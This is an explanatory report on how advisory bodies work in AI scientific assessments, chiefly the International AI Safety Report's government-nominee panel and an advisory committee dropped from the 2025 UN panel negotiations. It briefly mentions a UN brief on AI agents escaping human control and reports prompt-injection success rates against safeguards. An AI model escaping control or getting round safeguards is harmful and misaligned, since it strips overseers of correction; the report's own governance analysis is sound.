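# The Role of Advisory Bodies in International Scientific Assessment Panels on AI

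## What scientific assessment panels and their advisory bodies are

A scientific assessment panel is a group of experts that reviews existing research on a subject and reports the state of that research to governments. The experts don't run new studies or prescribe policy. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two newer ones cover artificial intelligence (AI). The International AI Safety Report assesses general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The British government commissioned it in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), a group of 40 experts, in August 2025.

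Some assessments have an advisory body, a committee that may give views on topics, experts or drafts but does not write the report. Governments often nominate its members. The International AI Safety Report has one, called the Expert Advisory Panel, but the UN panel does not. How much an advisory body matters depends on when its members can give their views and what happens when they disagree with the authors.

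### From the Bletchley summit to the first UN report

International assessment of AI developed along two lines. One began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where the UK commissioned a "state of the science" report with the support of 28 countries and the European Union (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). The other developed through the United Nations, where in 2024 a temporary group of experts advising the Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments and others on AI governance. Member states included both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on the details. *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, 2025) describes these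 talks as arduous.

The dates for the British-led report come from the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. The dates for the UN panel come from the UN's *FAQ*, except for the day of the first negotiating text, which comes from *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK announces the report at Bletchley and commissions Bengio to chair it |
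| May 2024 | Bengio and his writers publish an interim version |
| September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| January 2025 | The first full International AI Safety Report appears |
| 19 March 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain circulate the "zero draft", the first negotiating text for the UN panel |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the UN panel by consensus, in resolution 79/325 |
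| February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the 40 members |
| 3 March 2026 | The members meet for the first time and elect Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| July 2026 | The panel publishes its first report and presents it at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva |

The two bodies are now linked. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel issued its first thematic brief, on AI agents that escape human control, on 21 September 2026 (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

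### Bodies with similar names

"Advisory" has a broad and a narrow sense in this field. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) uses "scientific advisory committee" for any group of experts that informs policymakers, and counts the IPCC as one. By that usage, the whole UN panel is an advisory committee. In the narrower sense, an advisory body works alongside an assessment and advises the people who write the report.

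The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which made the 2024 proposals, was advisory only in the broad sense. It gave the Secretary-General policy advice on how countries might cooperate on governing AI, and disbanded once it had reported. The Secretary-General also has a Scientific Advisory Board, an internal group that covers all the sciences. Neither is an advisory body to the UN panel. The zero draft proposed something closer to one, a 40-member Advisory Committee within the panel, but the negotiators dropped it.

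A secretariat is the staff who organise meetings, handle documents and keep the work on time. According to the UN, the UN panel's secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Three people helped the panel to edit and draft its July 2026 report, and they answered to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. That arrangement suggests the organisers saw a risk that staff with no vote could still influence the text. The rules of the British-led report, published in February 2024 as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), make the secretariat responsible for collating the Expert Advisory Panel's comments and coordinating the edits that follow. Condensing thirty sets of comments into one list gives the secretariat some influence over which comments the chair notices.

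### The steps of an assessment

An assessment starts with its scope, the list of questions the authors will try to answer. At the International AI Safety Report, the chair settles the scope after hearing from the Expert Advisory Panel. Member states help set the scope at IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC. The General Assembly limited the UN panel's work to non-military uses of AI, so the panel left autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse out of its first report.

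The first thing an advisory body can offer is input on which topics a panel should assess. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which gathered member states' views before the zero draft, included a mild version of this, in which participants in the Global Dialogue could suggest areas for the panel to assess. Such suggestions don't alter any finding, but the power to fix the scope is strong because a government that can keep a question off the list never has to argue about the answer.

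The organisers then choose authors. For the UN's panel, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and the General Assembly appointed them. The chair of the International AI Safety Report picks its writers. An advisory body's second possible function is to propose experts or comment on candidates at this stage. This is separate from how the advisory body gets its own members. A government that names someone to the Expert Advisory Panel has nominated an adviser, not an author.

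The next stage is drafting, which an advisory body by definition does not take part in. The authors divide up the subject, collect studies and judge how far to trust them. They need a rule on what counts as evidence. Pouget and colleagues note that the IPCC's scientists rely on peer-reviewed literature, while IPBES also accepts government reports, other unreviewed work, and indigenous and local knowledge. AI moves too fast for peer review, so the UK's 2024 rules allow high-quality unreviewed sources. This leaves more to the authors' judgement and gives reviewers more to question.

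The third advisory function, and usually the most important, is reviewing drafts. People who did not write the text check it for missed studies, misread results and wording that would mislead people in their own country. They may see the chapters, the summary or both. The summary tends to get the most attention because ministers and their officials seldom read further. At the IPCC, government delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers.

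The last stage is publication, which can include a formal presentation to governments. Advisers may also have a role at this stage. The UK government, for example, expects members of the Expert Advisory Panel to promote the findings in their own countries.

The time an assessment takes varies widely. An IPCC report typically takes five to seven years. The UN panel produced its first report about three months after its first meeting, and in that time held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. A round of outside comment short enough to have little effect on the IPCC's schedule would have taken up a good part of the UN panel's.

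### Advising, approving, amending and vetoing

An example helps to distinguish these powers. Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities", and one government objects to it.

The objection is invented, but the sentence is based on a real one. The UN (2026) press release on the panel's first report included the warning that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The panel had evidence about both capabilities and safeguards. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months, and it found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. But no single scale measures both safeguards and capabilities, so a critic could dispute the wording. The sentence also plainly helps anyone who wants stricter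 regulation, even though it doesn't recommend any policy. A government might object because it knows of safeguards that have improved, or because it dislikes the policies the sentence could be used to support, and its letter could be the same in either case.

If the government's nominee may only *advise*, the letter goes to the authors or the chair, who decide whether to act on it. Advice can still change the text, since a good study of improved safeguards would give the chair a reason to narrow the claim. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, works roughly this way with governments, which supply data and review drafts but do not approve them.

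*Approving* means that the text cannot go out as an official document until the body agrees. A body with only this power does not write any of the text, but authors who need its consent have a motive to soften the sentence before anyone asks them to. *Amending* goes further, because the body itself can change the sentence to "Some safeguards are not keeping pace", and the report then contains words that the scientists did not choose.

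A *veto* is the power of one member to stop a text. Rules rarely need to mention it, because it follows from how a body makes decisions. A single government can hold up a text when approval requires consensus, but if two-thirds of a 30-member body can approve it, an objector needs ten allies to block it.

A body's name doesn't reliably show which of these powers it has. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an "Advisory Council" for the UN panel that would do more than advise. The council could amend the report, which would also need its approval, and it could make either decision by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

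### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Researchers commonly judge assessments by their credibility, legitimacy and relevance, three qualities that Cash and colleagues set out in work on environmental science, including *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). Credibility is the scientific adequacy of the evidence and arguments. Legitimacy is whether the process was unbiased, respected the differing values of the people concerned and treated opposing views fairly. Relevance, often called salience in the literature, is how well the assessment fits the decisions its readers have to make. According to *From regional climate models to usable information*, a report needs enough of all three. A scientifically sound report will go unused if it doesn't address questions that policymakers have, and a useful one may go unused if many countries see it as other countries' work.

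Giving governments a larger part can help with the second and third. Officials know which decisions are coming, and a country that has taken part finds it harder to dismiss the result. Pouget and colleagues say that involving policymakers in drafting is a powerful way to win acceptance, but that it also slows the process and that political interests can dilute the findings, especially where the science is uncertain and several wordings are defensible. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments may produce findings that policymakers cannot use.

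In the test case, the change to "some safeguards" might win the objecting government's support. It might also lead scientists elsewhere to suspect that "some" was the result of a bargain, even if the evidence supports it. Refusing to hear the objection would protect the authors from that suspicion but would give the government a fair complaint about the process.

Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed 35 senior staff of the World Health Organization and found that organisers designing expert committees often had to trade some of one quality for another. They also concluded that full independence means autonomy from the institutions that convene or fund a committee, those that employ its members, and those that receive its advice. In international AI assessment, a single government can fill all three roles. Germany, Japan and Spain, for instance, each gave the UN panel money or other support,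 have a national among its members, and receive its reports.

Some kinds of participation improve both the science and the fairness of a report, so the trade-off does not always hold. The UN panel's first report describes a case in which machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A reviewer from the region is far more likely than one from California to notice if a draft on AI in medicine omits such failures.

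The stage at which governments take part also matters a great deal. For this reason, Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports. Governments and scientists would work out the text of one together under the UN, slowly, much as at the IPCC. For the other, independent scientists would assess the risks of the most advanced systems every year, and policymakers would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The General Assembly chose a third design for its own panel in 2025. It asked for a yearly report on opportunities as well as risks, and left the wording to the panel's 40 experts.

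## How government nominees advise the chair of the International AI Safety Report

About 30 governments each name one person to the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report. The nominees comment on what the report should cover and on its drafts. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, decides what to do with them, and a nominee who still disagrees can have the objection printed. Bengio and his writers have now produced an interim report, two full reports and two short updates, so the rules can be compared with what happened.

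### The rules of February 2024

The UK government planned for an advisory panel from the start. On the last day of the Bletchley summit, it announced in its statement *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that "representatives from countries attending the Summit and other partner countries" would advise Bengio. It published the detailed rules, called "principles and procedures", on 1 February 2024.

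Under these rules, each government picks its own nominee. Nominees don't have to have scientific training or be independent of the government, and the chair has no part in the choice. The secretariat assembles the panel, which should meet at least twice while each report is being produced, with Bengio presiding. In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel for comments that shaped the scope and for later comments on the full draft.

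After the secretariat collates the comments, it and the chair try to bring the members to a consensus on the content. The rules don't define consensus or provide for a vote. If members still disagree after their meetings, the chair decides. The panel receives a near-final version, and any member who still holds a different view may have it noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A printed dissent can't reverse the chair's decision, but the prospect of one may give a nominee some leverage. A chair who wants governments to treat the report as common ground has a reason to reword a sentence if doing so would avoid published objections from several countries.

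The chair has the final say on the report's scope, its content and exact wording, and who joins the writing group, so the advisers don't choose the writers. A government that thinks the writers are too alarmed or too relaxed about AI can only tell Bengio so. The panel has no special standing on this question, because its stated task is to advise on content, while the secretariat is explicitly tasked with advising on the make-up of the writing group.

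Bengio used his authority openly in the first full report, which the UK government published in January 2025. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models at programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note under his title as chair, telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since then. A body that needed its members' agreement would have struggled to add such a note in the few weeks before publication.

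The rules don't require the chair to answer comments in writing or anyone to publish them, so an outsider can compare editions but can't trace a change to the person who asked for it. There is also no procedure for choosing or replacing a chair. The UK commissioned Bengio and later agreed with the participating countries that he would stay on for 2025. A government that wanted a different kind of report would gain more from a say in choosing the chair than from commenting on drafts.

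### Writers, senior advisers, reviewers and secretariat

The government nominees are one of several groups involved in the report, and are separate from the writing group, which drafts the chapters. The writing group had 16 members for the interim report, plus a scientific lead. By February 2026 it had grown to more than 30, with two lead writers and three chapter leads under Bengio (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Its members come mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks.

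The senior advisers are researchers who guide and support the writers. The interim report had 26 of them, according to *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on Bengio's website. They have included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Like the government nominees, they advise, but Bengio, as chair, appoints them, and the 2024 rules give them no right to a printed dissent.

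For the interim report, Bengio took comments from only a few civil society organisations and none from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited both to submit evidence for the full report. The January 2025 edition lists 14 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu, along with 19 civil society bodies. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies, this time including OpenAI, and about 30 civil society bodies. A few organisations reviewed the report and also had people who helped write it. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, for example, led a chapter of the 2026 edition, which SaferAI also reviewed.

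The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, has hosted the secretariat since the interim report, with help from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at the British institute and five at Mila. The secretariat handles the panel's comments and advises the chair on making the report suitable for policymakers. Because this is partly a matter of wording, British civil servants can comment on the text through a channel that no other government has.

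Bengio and colleagues write that subject experts read early drafts of the 2026 edition, and that a consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and the industry and civil society reviewers. They place all three groups at the same stage, so a government nominee apparently saw the full text no earlier than a reviewer at Microsoft did.

### Officials, academics and company staff

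Governments have sent many kinds of people to the panel, not only scientists. According to the affiliations listed in the January 2025 edition, 14 of the 30 countries sent a government science adviser or someone from a ministry or government agency. Eight chose people at universities or research institutes, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and three chose people at companies. The other five nominees are harder to classify. They include Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe, who works for a public research funder, and Haroon Sheikh of the Netherlands, who belongs to a council that advises the Dutch government on policy.

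An official and a professor have the same formal rights on the panel, but an official can collect views from several departments and submit something close to a national position, while a professor is more likely to give a personal reading of the evidence. The rules don't require members to say whose views they are giving, so the chair has to guess how widely a comment is supported within the member's government.

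Because governments could choose their nominees freely, Japan was able to nominate Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony Group, in 2024, even though Bengio had kept company representatives out of the interim report's review. As chair, Bengio could decide not to consult companies, but he could not reject a government's nominee for working at one.

Membership has changed a good deal. The UK first nominated Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and then Chris Johnson, who holds the equivalent post in the department responsible for the report. Kenya's seat passed from Mary Kerema to Nusu Mwamanzi and then, it seems, back to Kerema. When the UK government updated its list on 4 July 2025, Australia and the Philippines had no nominee. The planning phase for the 2026 edition ended that month, so both countries may have missed part of the discussion about its scope.

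Both seats were filled in time for that edition. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, as Australia's representative. The 2026 edition again lists the Philippines among the nominating countries.

### Why the membership counts differ

Official documents give different figures for the size of the panel, mostly because some writers count the European Union as a country and others don't. The remaining differences come from a few additions and one departure.

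The summit's own lists of countries differed. A UK government press release listed 28 states and the EU as backing the Bletchley Declaration. The statement commissioning the report, issued a day after the declaration, added Mexico as a 29th state. New Zealand was on neither list but had a nominee by the time of the interim report, bringing the number of states to 30.

The rules of February 2024 provide for 31 representatives of nations "present at the Bletchley Summit", plus one from the UN. *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, a UK government press release of the same day, refers to 30 nations, the EU and the UN. The two descriptions match, at 32 people, if the EU is one of the 31 "nations" in the rules. "Present" was imprecise, since New Zealand is not on the summit lists, and British officials have usually written "invited" since. In May 2024, the UK government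 credited the interim report to "over 30 nations" as well as the EU and the UN, although the report lists exactly 30 nations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had joined by January 2025, which brought the total to 33. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), short reports on developments between the full editions, still listed 30 countries in October and November. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the number at 29 for the 2026 edition, which also refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". That phrase is correct only because it includes the three organisations as well as the 29 countries.

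| Date | Publication | Countries | Organisations | US nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | 30 | EU, UN | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce |
| January 2025 | First full report | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce |
| July 2025 | Updated list of members | 30, two of them without a nominee | EU, UN, OECD | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce |
| October and November 2025 | Two key updates | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | No names printed |
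| February 2026 | Second full report | 29 | EU, UN, OECD | None |

### The United States in the 2026 edition

The United States is the country missing in 2026. Its last known nominee was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The department did not explain the decision. The administration may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been avoiding international commitments, since it also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

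The American decision did not delay or visibly alter the report, because no government's consent was necessary. But it weakened the report's backing, which includes China's government but no longer the US government, the one best placed to regulate the many American companies whose systems the report assesses.

American researchers stayed involved, and the 2026 edition drew on American expertise about as heavily as before. Nine of its writers and several of its senior advisers worked at universities in the United States, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sent comments.

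Under the 2024 rules, a country with a specific complaint could have kept its seat and had the complaint printed. A country that leaves avoids any association with the report, but readers can't tell which findings, if any, its government disputes.

### Ireland's two objections

Only the interim report has a section headed "Differing views". Any member of the 32-person panel could add a note to it, but only Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe did, contributing two.

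In the first note, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as undecided, but he thought its language could leave readers feeling that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take it less seriously. In the second note, he asked for more coverage in future editions of how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and of the regulations that could reduce the harm. He also wanted the report to cover pre-release assessments of AI systems' effects on human rights, and called their absence a significant omission.

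The first complaint may have had some effect. The opening pages of the January 2025 edition contain a new remark that AI helps individuals and organisations be more effective "most of the time, in most applications". The interim report also mentioned benefits, but more conditionally. Without the panel's comments, there is no way to know whether Seoighe's note led to the change or Bengio and the writers would have made it anyway.

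Despite the second complaint, the report later narrowed its scope. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced systems. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had addressed. Bengio and colleagues present the report as a complement to work on wider concerns such as human rights, including the UN panel's work. Bengio narrowed the scope after what he called extensive consultation, and some governments may have asked for this. Still, a nominee's printed request for broader coverage did not bind the chair.

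Neither of the two full reports lists a "Differing views" section in its table of contents. The rules allow a brief objection to appear in a footnote instead, but the panel has certainly not dissented formally often. The writers may have satisfied most people before the final draft. The text also describes disagreements among researchers, so a nominee who holds a minority scientific view may already find it there. Or governments may see little reason to object to a document that doesn't bind them. Because any of these could explain the low number of dissents, it is weak evidence that 30 governments agree with the findings.

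### From "advise" to "technical feedback only"

The 2024 rules applied only to the first report, in its interim and full versions, and required a review and update before any further report. The UK government page that carries the rules has no updated version, though one may exist elsewhere. The page's log, which runs to July 2025, records one change since publication, a new list of members. By then the planning of the second report was nearly over, and the page still presented the February 2024 document as the panel's rules.

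The 2026 edition briefly describes its own process, and the description matches the old rules on the main points. The chair has ultimate responsibility, the writers have full discretion over the content, and they take up reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The description doesn't mention a search for consensus within the panel or a right to record dissent. Those procedures may have continued informally, but a government that wanted to rely on them in 2026 would have had to cite a document written for the previous report.

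The description of the panel's role changed after the January 2025 report, which has no statement limiting the panel to technical feedback or disclaiming policy endorsement. The *First Key Update* of October 2025 states that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy. The same words appear in the November update and in the 2026 edition.

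Earlier descriptions had given governments a much larger role. At the launch Bengio said that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing". On the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page, officials wrote that the panel oversaw the work on the interim report. Even in 2026 the International AI Safety Report team described the report in a press release as "backed by" the panel. Organisers have a motive to emphasise governments' involvement when they present a report, but to play it down in the report itself, because readers may doubt the independence of the science and governments may not want responsibility for every finding.

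Every edition of the report carries a disclaimer about whose views it contains. Until October 2025 the wording was that the report "does not represent" the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. From November the organisers softened this to "does not necessarily represent". Under either wording, a country's place on the list of nominators shows only that it took part, and its government may not accept the conclusions.

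### The test sentence under these rules

Suppose a draft of a new edition includes the sentence "Safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities", and one government wants it changed. Its nominee would do best to send evidence, some of which is already in the report series. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported a slow fall in the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. They also found that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled in a year, to at least 12.

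The writers could answer with findings from the same series, and neither side would be misreporting the research. Attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Within a year, the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete had grown from under ten minutes to about half an hour, according to the 2026 edition.

The secretariat would add the objection to its collated comments, perhaps next to one from a nominee who finds the sentence too mild. At the panel's meeting, Bengio might propose "Safeguards have improved, but determined attackers can still get past many of them". This wording acknowledges the improvement, as the objecting government wanted, and keeps the warning. It also drops the comparison with capabilities, which some of the writers may have considered the main point. If the members accept it, the published report will contain no sign of the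 dispute.

If nominees' objections to a sentence can't be resolved, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides. He can keep the original sentence however many nominees object. The near-final draft then goes back to the panel, and an objecting nominee can ask for a note. The sentence would stay unchanged, with a footnote or an entry at the back recording, for example, that one country's nominee considers it too sweeping. The UK would still expect that nominee to promote the report's findings at home.

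Because nominees are asked for "technical feedback only", a nominee whose government objects to the policies that a sentence in the report might support would have to base the objection on evidence. Whatever the motive, the objection should come with studies that the writers can check.

### Objections to the arrangement

Critics could object that one person has the final say over a report issued in the name of so many countries. Bengio also takes part in the debate the report describes. He has warned for years that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and other prominent researchers think such warnings are nonsense. Seoighe's note about the negative tone shows that at least one adviser found the first text slanted.

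The organisers have some good replies. On the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, officials describe the rules as agreed between the chair and the panel, so the nominees accepted the chair's authority at the outset. The rules also require the authors to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. Bengio has also included people who do not share his views. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, two of the best-known sceptics about catastrophic AI risk, have worked on both full reports, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer.

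These replies address bias better than accountability. A nominee who suspects that the chair ignored a sound comment has no one to appeal to, and outsiders can't judge the complaint because they never see the comment. The organisers could publish the comments with the writers' answers, which would leave the chair's authority intact. Publishing them would take staff time, and some officials might write more cautiously if they knew their remarks would become public.

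The second complaint is about the UK, which commissioned the report, chose the chair, provides most of the secretariat, owns the copyright and has its own nominee on the panel. Bengio has answered that he made independence a priority and that the British government agreed the scientists should have it in full. Officials go further on the same page and state that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Taken literally, this can't be quite right, because government nominees and companies commented on drafts and, according to the same page, the authors included feedback where needed. The organisers can still fairly claim that no government or company could require a change.

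The UK has also described its role as temporary. It announced that it had agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they found a suitable long-term international home for the report. A year later, the British institute and Mila still provided the secretariat for the 2026 edition. Keeping the same secretariat helps because its staff know the work. The first full report missed its end-of-2024 deadline by about a month, but the interim report and both full reports came out before the summits at which the organisers planned to present them. However, each edition produced in London makes it slightly harder to describe the UK's role as temporary.

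The last complaint is about which countries have seats. With small adjustments, the panel consists of the countries the UK invited to a summit in 2023. Africa has three seats (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), as does Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). South Africa, Argentina, Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam have none. Over 160 UN members have no nominee of their own, although AI developed elsewhere affects their people too.

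In the organisers' defence, a small panel is easier to consult on a yearly schedule, and the UN's nominee has sat on it from the beginning. There are also more reviewers from outside the usual centres. The 2026 list includes the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda and the Kenyan company Qhala. Although these reviewers can improve the text, they can't give their governments a stake in the result.

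The organisers could widen the membership. The 2023 statement allowed for "other partner countries", and the 2024 rules called for the organisers to reconsider the membership after each AI summit. Summits were held in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. Between the interim report and the 2026 edition, the panel gained the OECD, lost the United States and added no countries.

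## The advisory committee proposed and dropped in the 2025 United Nations negotiations

For eight weeks in the spring of 2025, the draft plan for the UN panel included a 40-member Advisory Committee that the General Assembly would elect. Its only stated duty as a body was to "contribute" to the panel's work. The negotiators then replaced it with a regular meeting of governments, dropped that too, and agreed instead to let governments give their views in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

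### The mandate and the first talks

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*. It wanted the panel to supply impartial and reliable knowledge about AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. In the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed that the panel would be independent, draw on many disciplines, and assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They left its structure for later talks. The President of the General Assembly appointed Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, as co-facilitators of those talks.

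The co-facilitators first met the member states on 17 January 2025. Their paper of 28 February, which set out the main ideas so far, described a single body of independent experts with no advisory committee. Anyone could nominate candidates, and a selection committee would oversee the choice. The only outside input on the panel's work would come from participants in the Global Dialogue, who could suggest areas to assess.

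The Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries, had already asked for a quite different model, one "akin to the IPCC", at the second consultation on 19 February (Group of 77, 2025). Government representatives would make up a plenary, and member states would elect a small Bureau to steer the work between plenary meetings. Independent scientists would do the assessing in working groups. On 14 March the Group of 77 repeated the proposal and "strongly" rejected the selection committee, which it considered unnecessary if governments elected the Bureau. It argued that balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility required several tiers, with separate roles for governments and experts.

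The co-facilitators published the zero draft five days later. It had two tiers, but governments did not sit on either of them.

### The two committees in the zero draft

Under the draft, the panel would have had 60 members in two committees, all serving in a personal capacity for three-year terms, renewable once. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, printed the draft's operative paragraphs alongside its own comments (ICC, 2025).

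The Secretary-General would appoint the 20 members of the Expert Committee, after inviting nominations from governments, other interested groups and networks of AI experts. He would also pick its two chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country. The committee would oversee everything the panel produced. It would define the research areas, set up working groups to prepare the assessments, choose each group's chair from among its own members and invite outside experts.

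The General Assembly would have elected the Advisory Committee's 40 members, with eight seats for each of the UN's five regional groups. The African, Asia-Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean groups, which consist mostly of developing countries, would have held 24 seats. Eastern Europe, with 23 countries, would have had as many seats as Africa, with 54.

The draft has one sentence on what these 40 people would do as a body. They "shall contribute to the Panel's outputs led by the Expert Committee". Measured against the usual functions of an advisory body, that is very little:

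- **Topics.** The Advisory Committee had no role. The Expert Committee would define the research areas, and the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue would pass on participants' suggestions.
- **Nominations.** It could neither propose members of the Expert Committee nor comment on candidates. The draft didn't even explain how people would become candidates for the Advisory Committee itself.
- **Drafts and summaries.** It had no right to see a draft, no comment period and no power of approval. The draft didn't provide for a separate summary for policymakers, only for "one annual report synthesizing key AI research trends".

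Members of the Advisory Committee could also have helped write the report, because the Expert Committee could assign people from both committees to the working groups that would prepare the assessments. This makes the committee's name misleading, since a strictly advisory body doesn't take part in drafting. By contrast, the government nominees who advise on the International AI Safety Report comment on the full draft but can't write any of it.

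If a working group had drafted the sentence "Safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities", a government that disliked it would have had no formal way to object before publication. An Advisory Committee member from that country might have agreed with the objection, but would have had to present it as a personal view. If the Expert Committee had assigned that member to the working group, they could have argued for different wording during drafting. Otherwise they could only have "contributed", and it was unclear what that meant. Either way, the 20 experts would have had the final say, because they oversaw all outputs.

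### What business and civil society groups wanted changed

The co-facilitators held an information session for outside groups on 2 April, the day after governments first went through the draft. Two business associations and a coalition of civil society organisations submitted written comments. The business associations mostly asked for seats, while the coalition asked for the purpose of the Advisory Committee to be explained.

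ICC welcomed the draft's approach to the Expert Committee, which it considered small and agile enough to keep up with AI. It wanted company scientists to be eligible, arguing that much of the expertise is in companies, and it wanted fair representation for every sector in the working groups. It also asked how the Assembly would elect the Advisory Committee and recommended that individuals be able to apply openly. It wrote nothing in the space beside the Advisory Committee's one duty.

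The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, edited the draft to insert the word "multistakeholder" before the name of each committee, so that both would be open to people from industry and other groups. It also asked for "clear mechanisms for preventing undue political interference in any outputs", but its edits don't include any. It did not change the sentence on the Advisory Committee's contribution.

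Seven civil society organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, and three individuals signed Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), dated 4 April. They objected to a "government-centric approach" to the panel's composition and said the draft didn't specify the nature, timing or weight of the Advisory Committee's contribution. They thought this could make the process opaque and political, and let the committee "mediate or neutralise the substance of the Panel's outputs". They added that experts would have little reason to work unpaid for a panel that wasn't truly independent.

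The advisory committee had no formal power to neutralise the panel's work, because the Expert Committee was in charge of all outputs. The practical danger was that governments could influence who drafted the report. The elected members would have outnumbered the appointed ones by two to one, and a panel with a yearly report to write would probably have needed many of them in its working groups. If governments had campaigned for their own candidates, as they often do in UN elections, some of the drafters might have owed their seats to a foreign ministry. The promise to serve in a personal capacity offers some protection, but it is hard to enforce.

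The coalition did not want to exclude governments entirely. It accepted that the panel would need "appropriate political buy-in" to succeed, but argued that this should come from basing the work on human rights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took the opposite view of the same draft and proposed turning the committee into a council of 40 member states.

### How the revisions divided up the committee's functions

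Governments discussed the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). The first revision, known as rev1, followed on 15 May and dropped the Advisory Committee. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the replacement as a single panel of 40 experts with two new bodies around it.

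The first new body was an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people, which would choose the panel's members. The Secretary-General would appoint ten of the 20. Member states would nominate the other ten, and a new "Plenary on AI" would elect them. This Plenary was the second new body, a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year. It would also hear progress reports from the panel, discuss its work, "provide input" to it, and set the date and place of the next Global Dialogue.

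The Plenary on AI was closer in function to an advisory body than the Advisory Committee had been. It could comment on the panel's work at regular meetings but would not help write it. CADE's account mentions no power to approve or amend a report, so the Plenary would have been much weaker than its counterpart at the IPCC. Its members would have spoken for governments, however, which members of the Advisory Committee could not have done.

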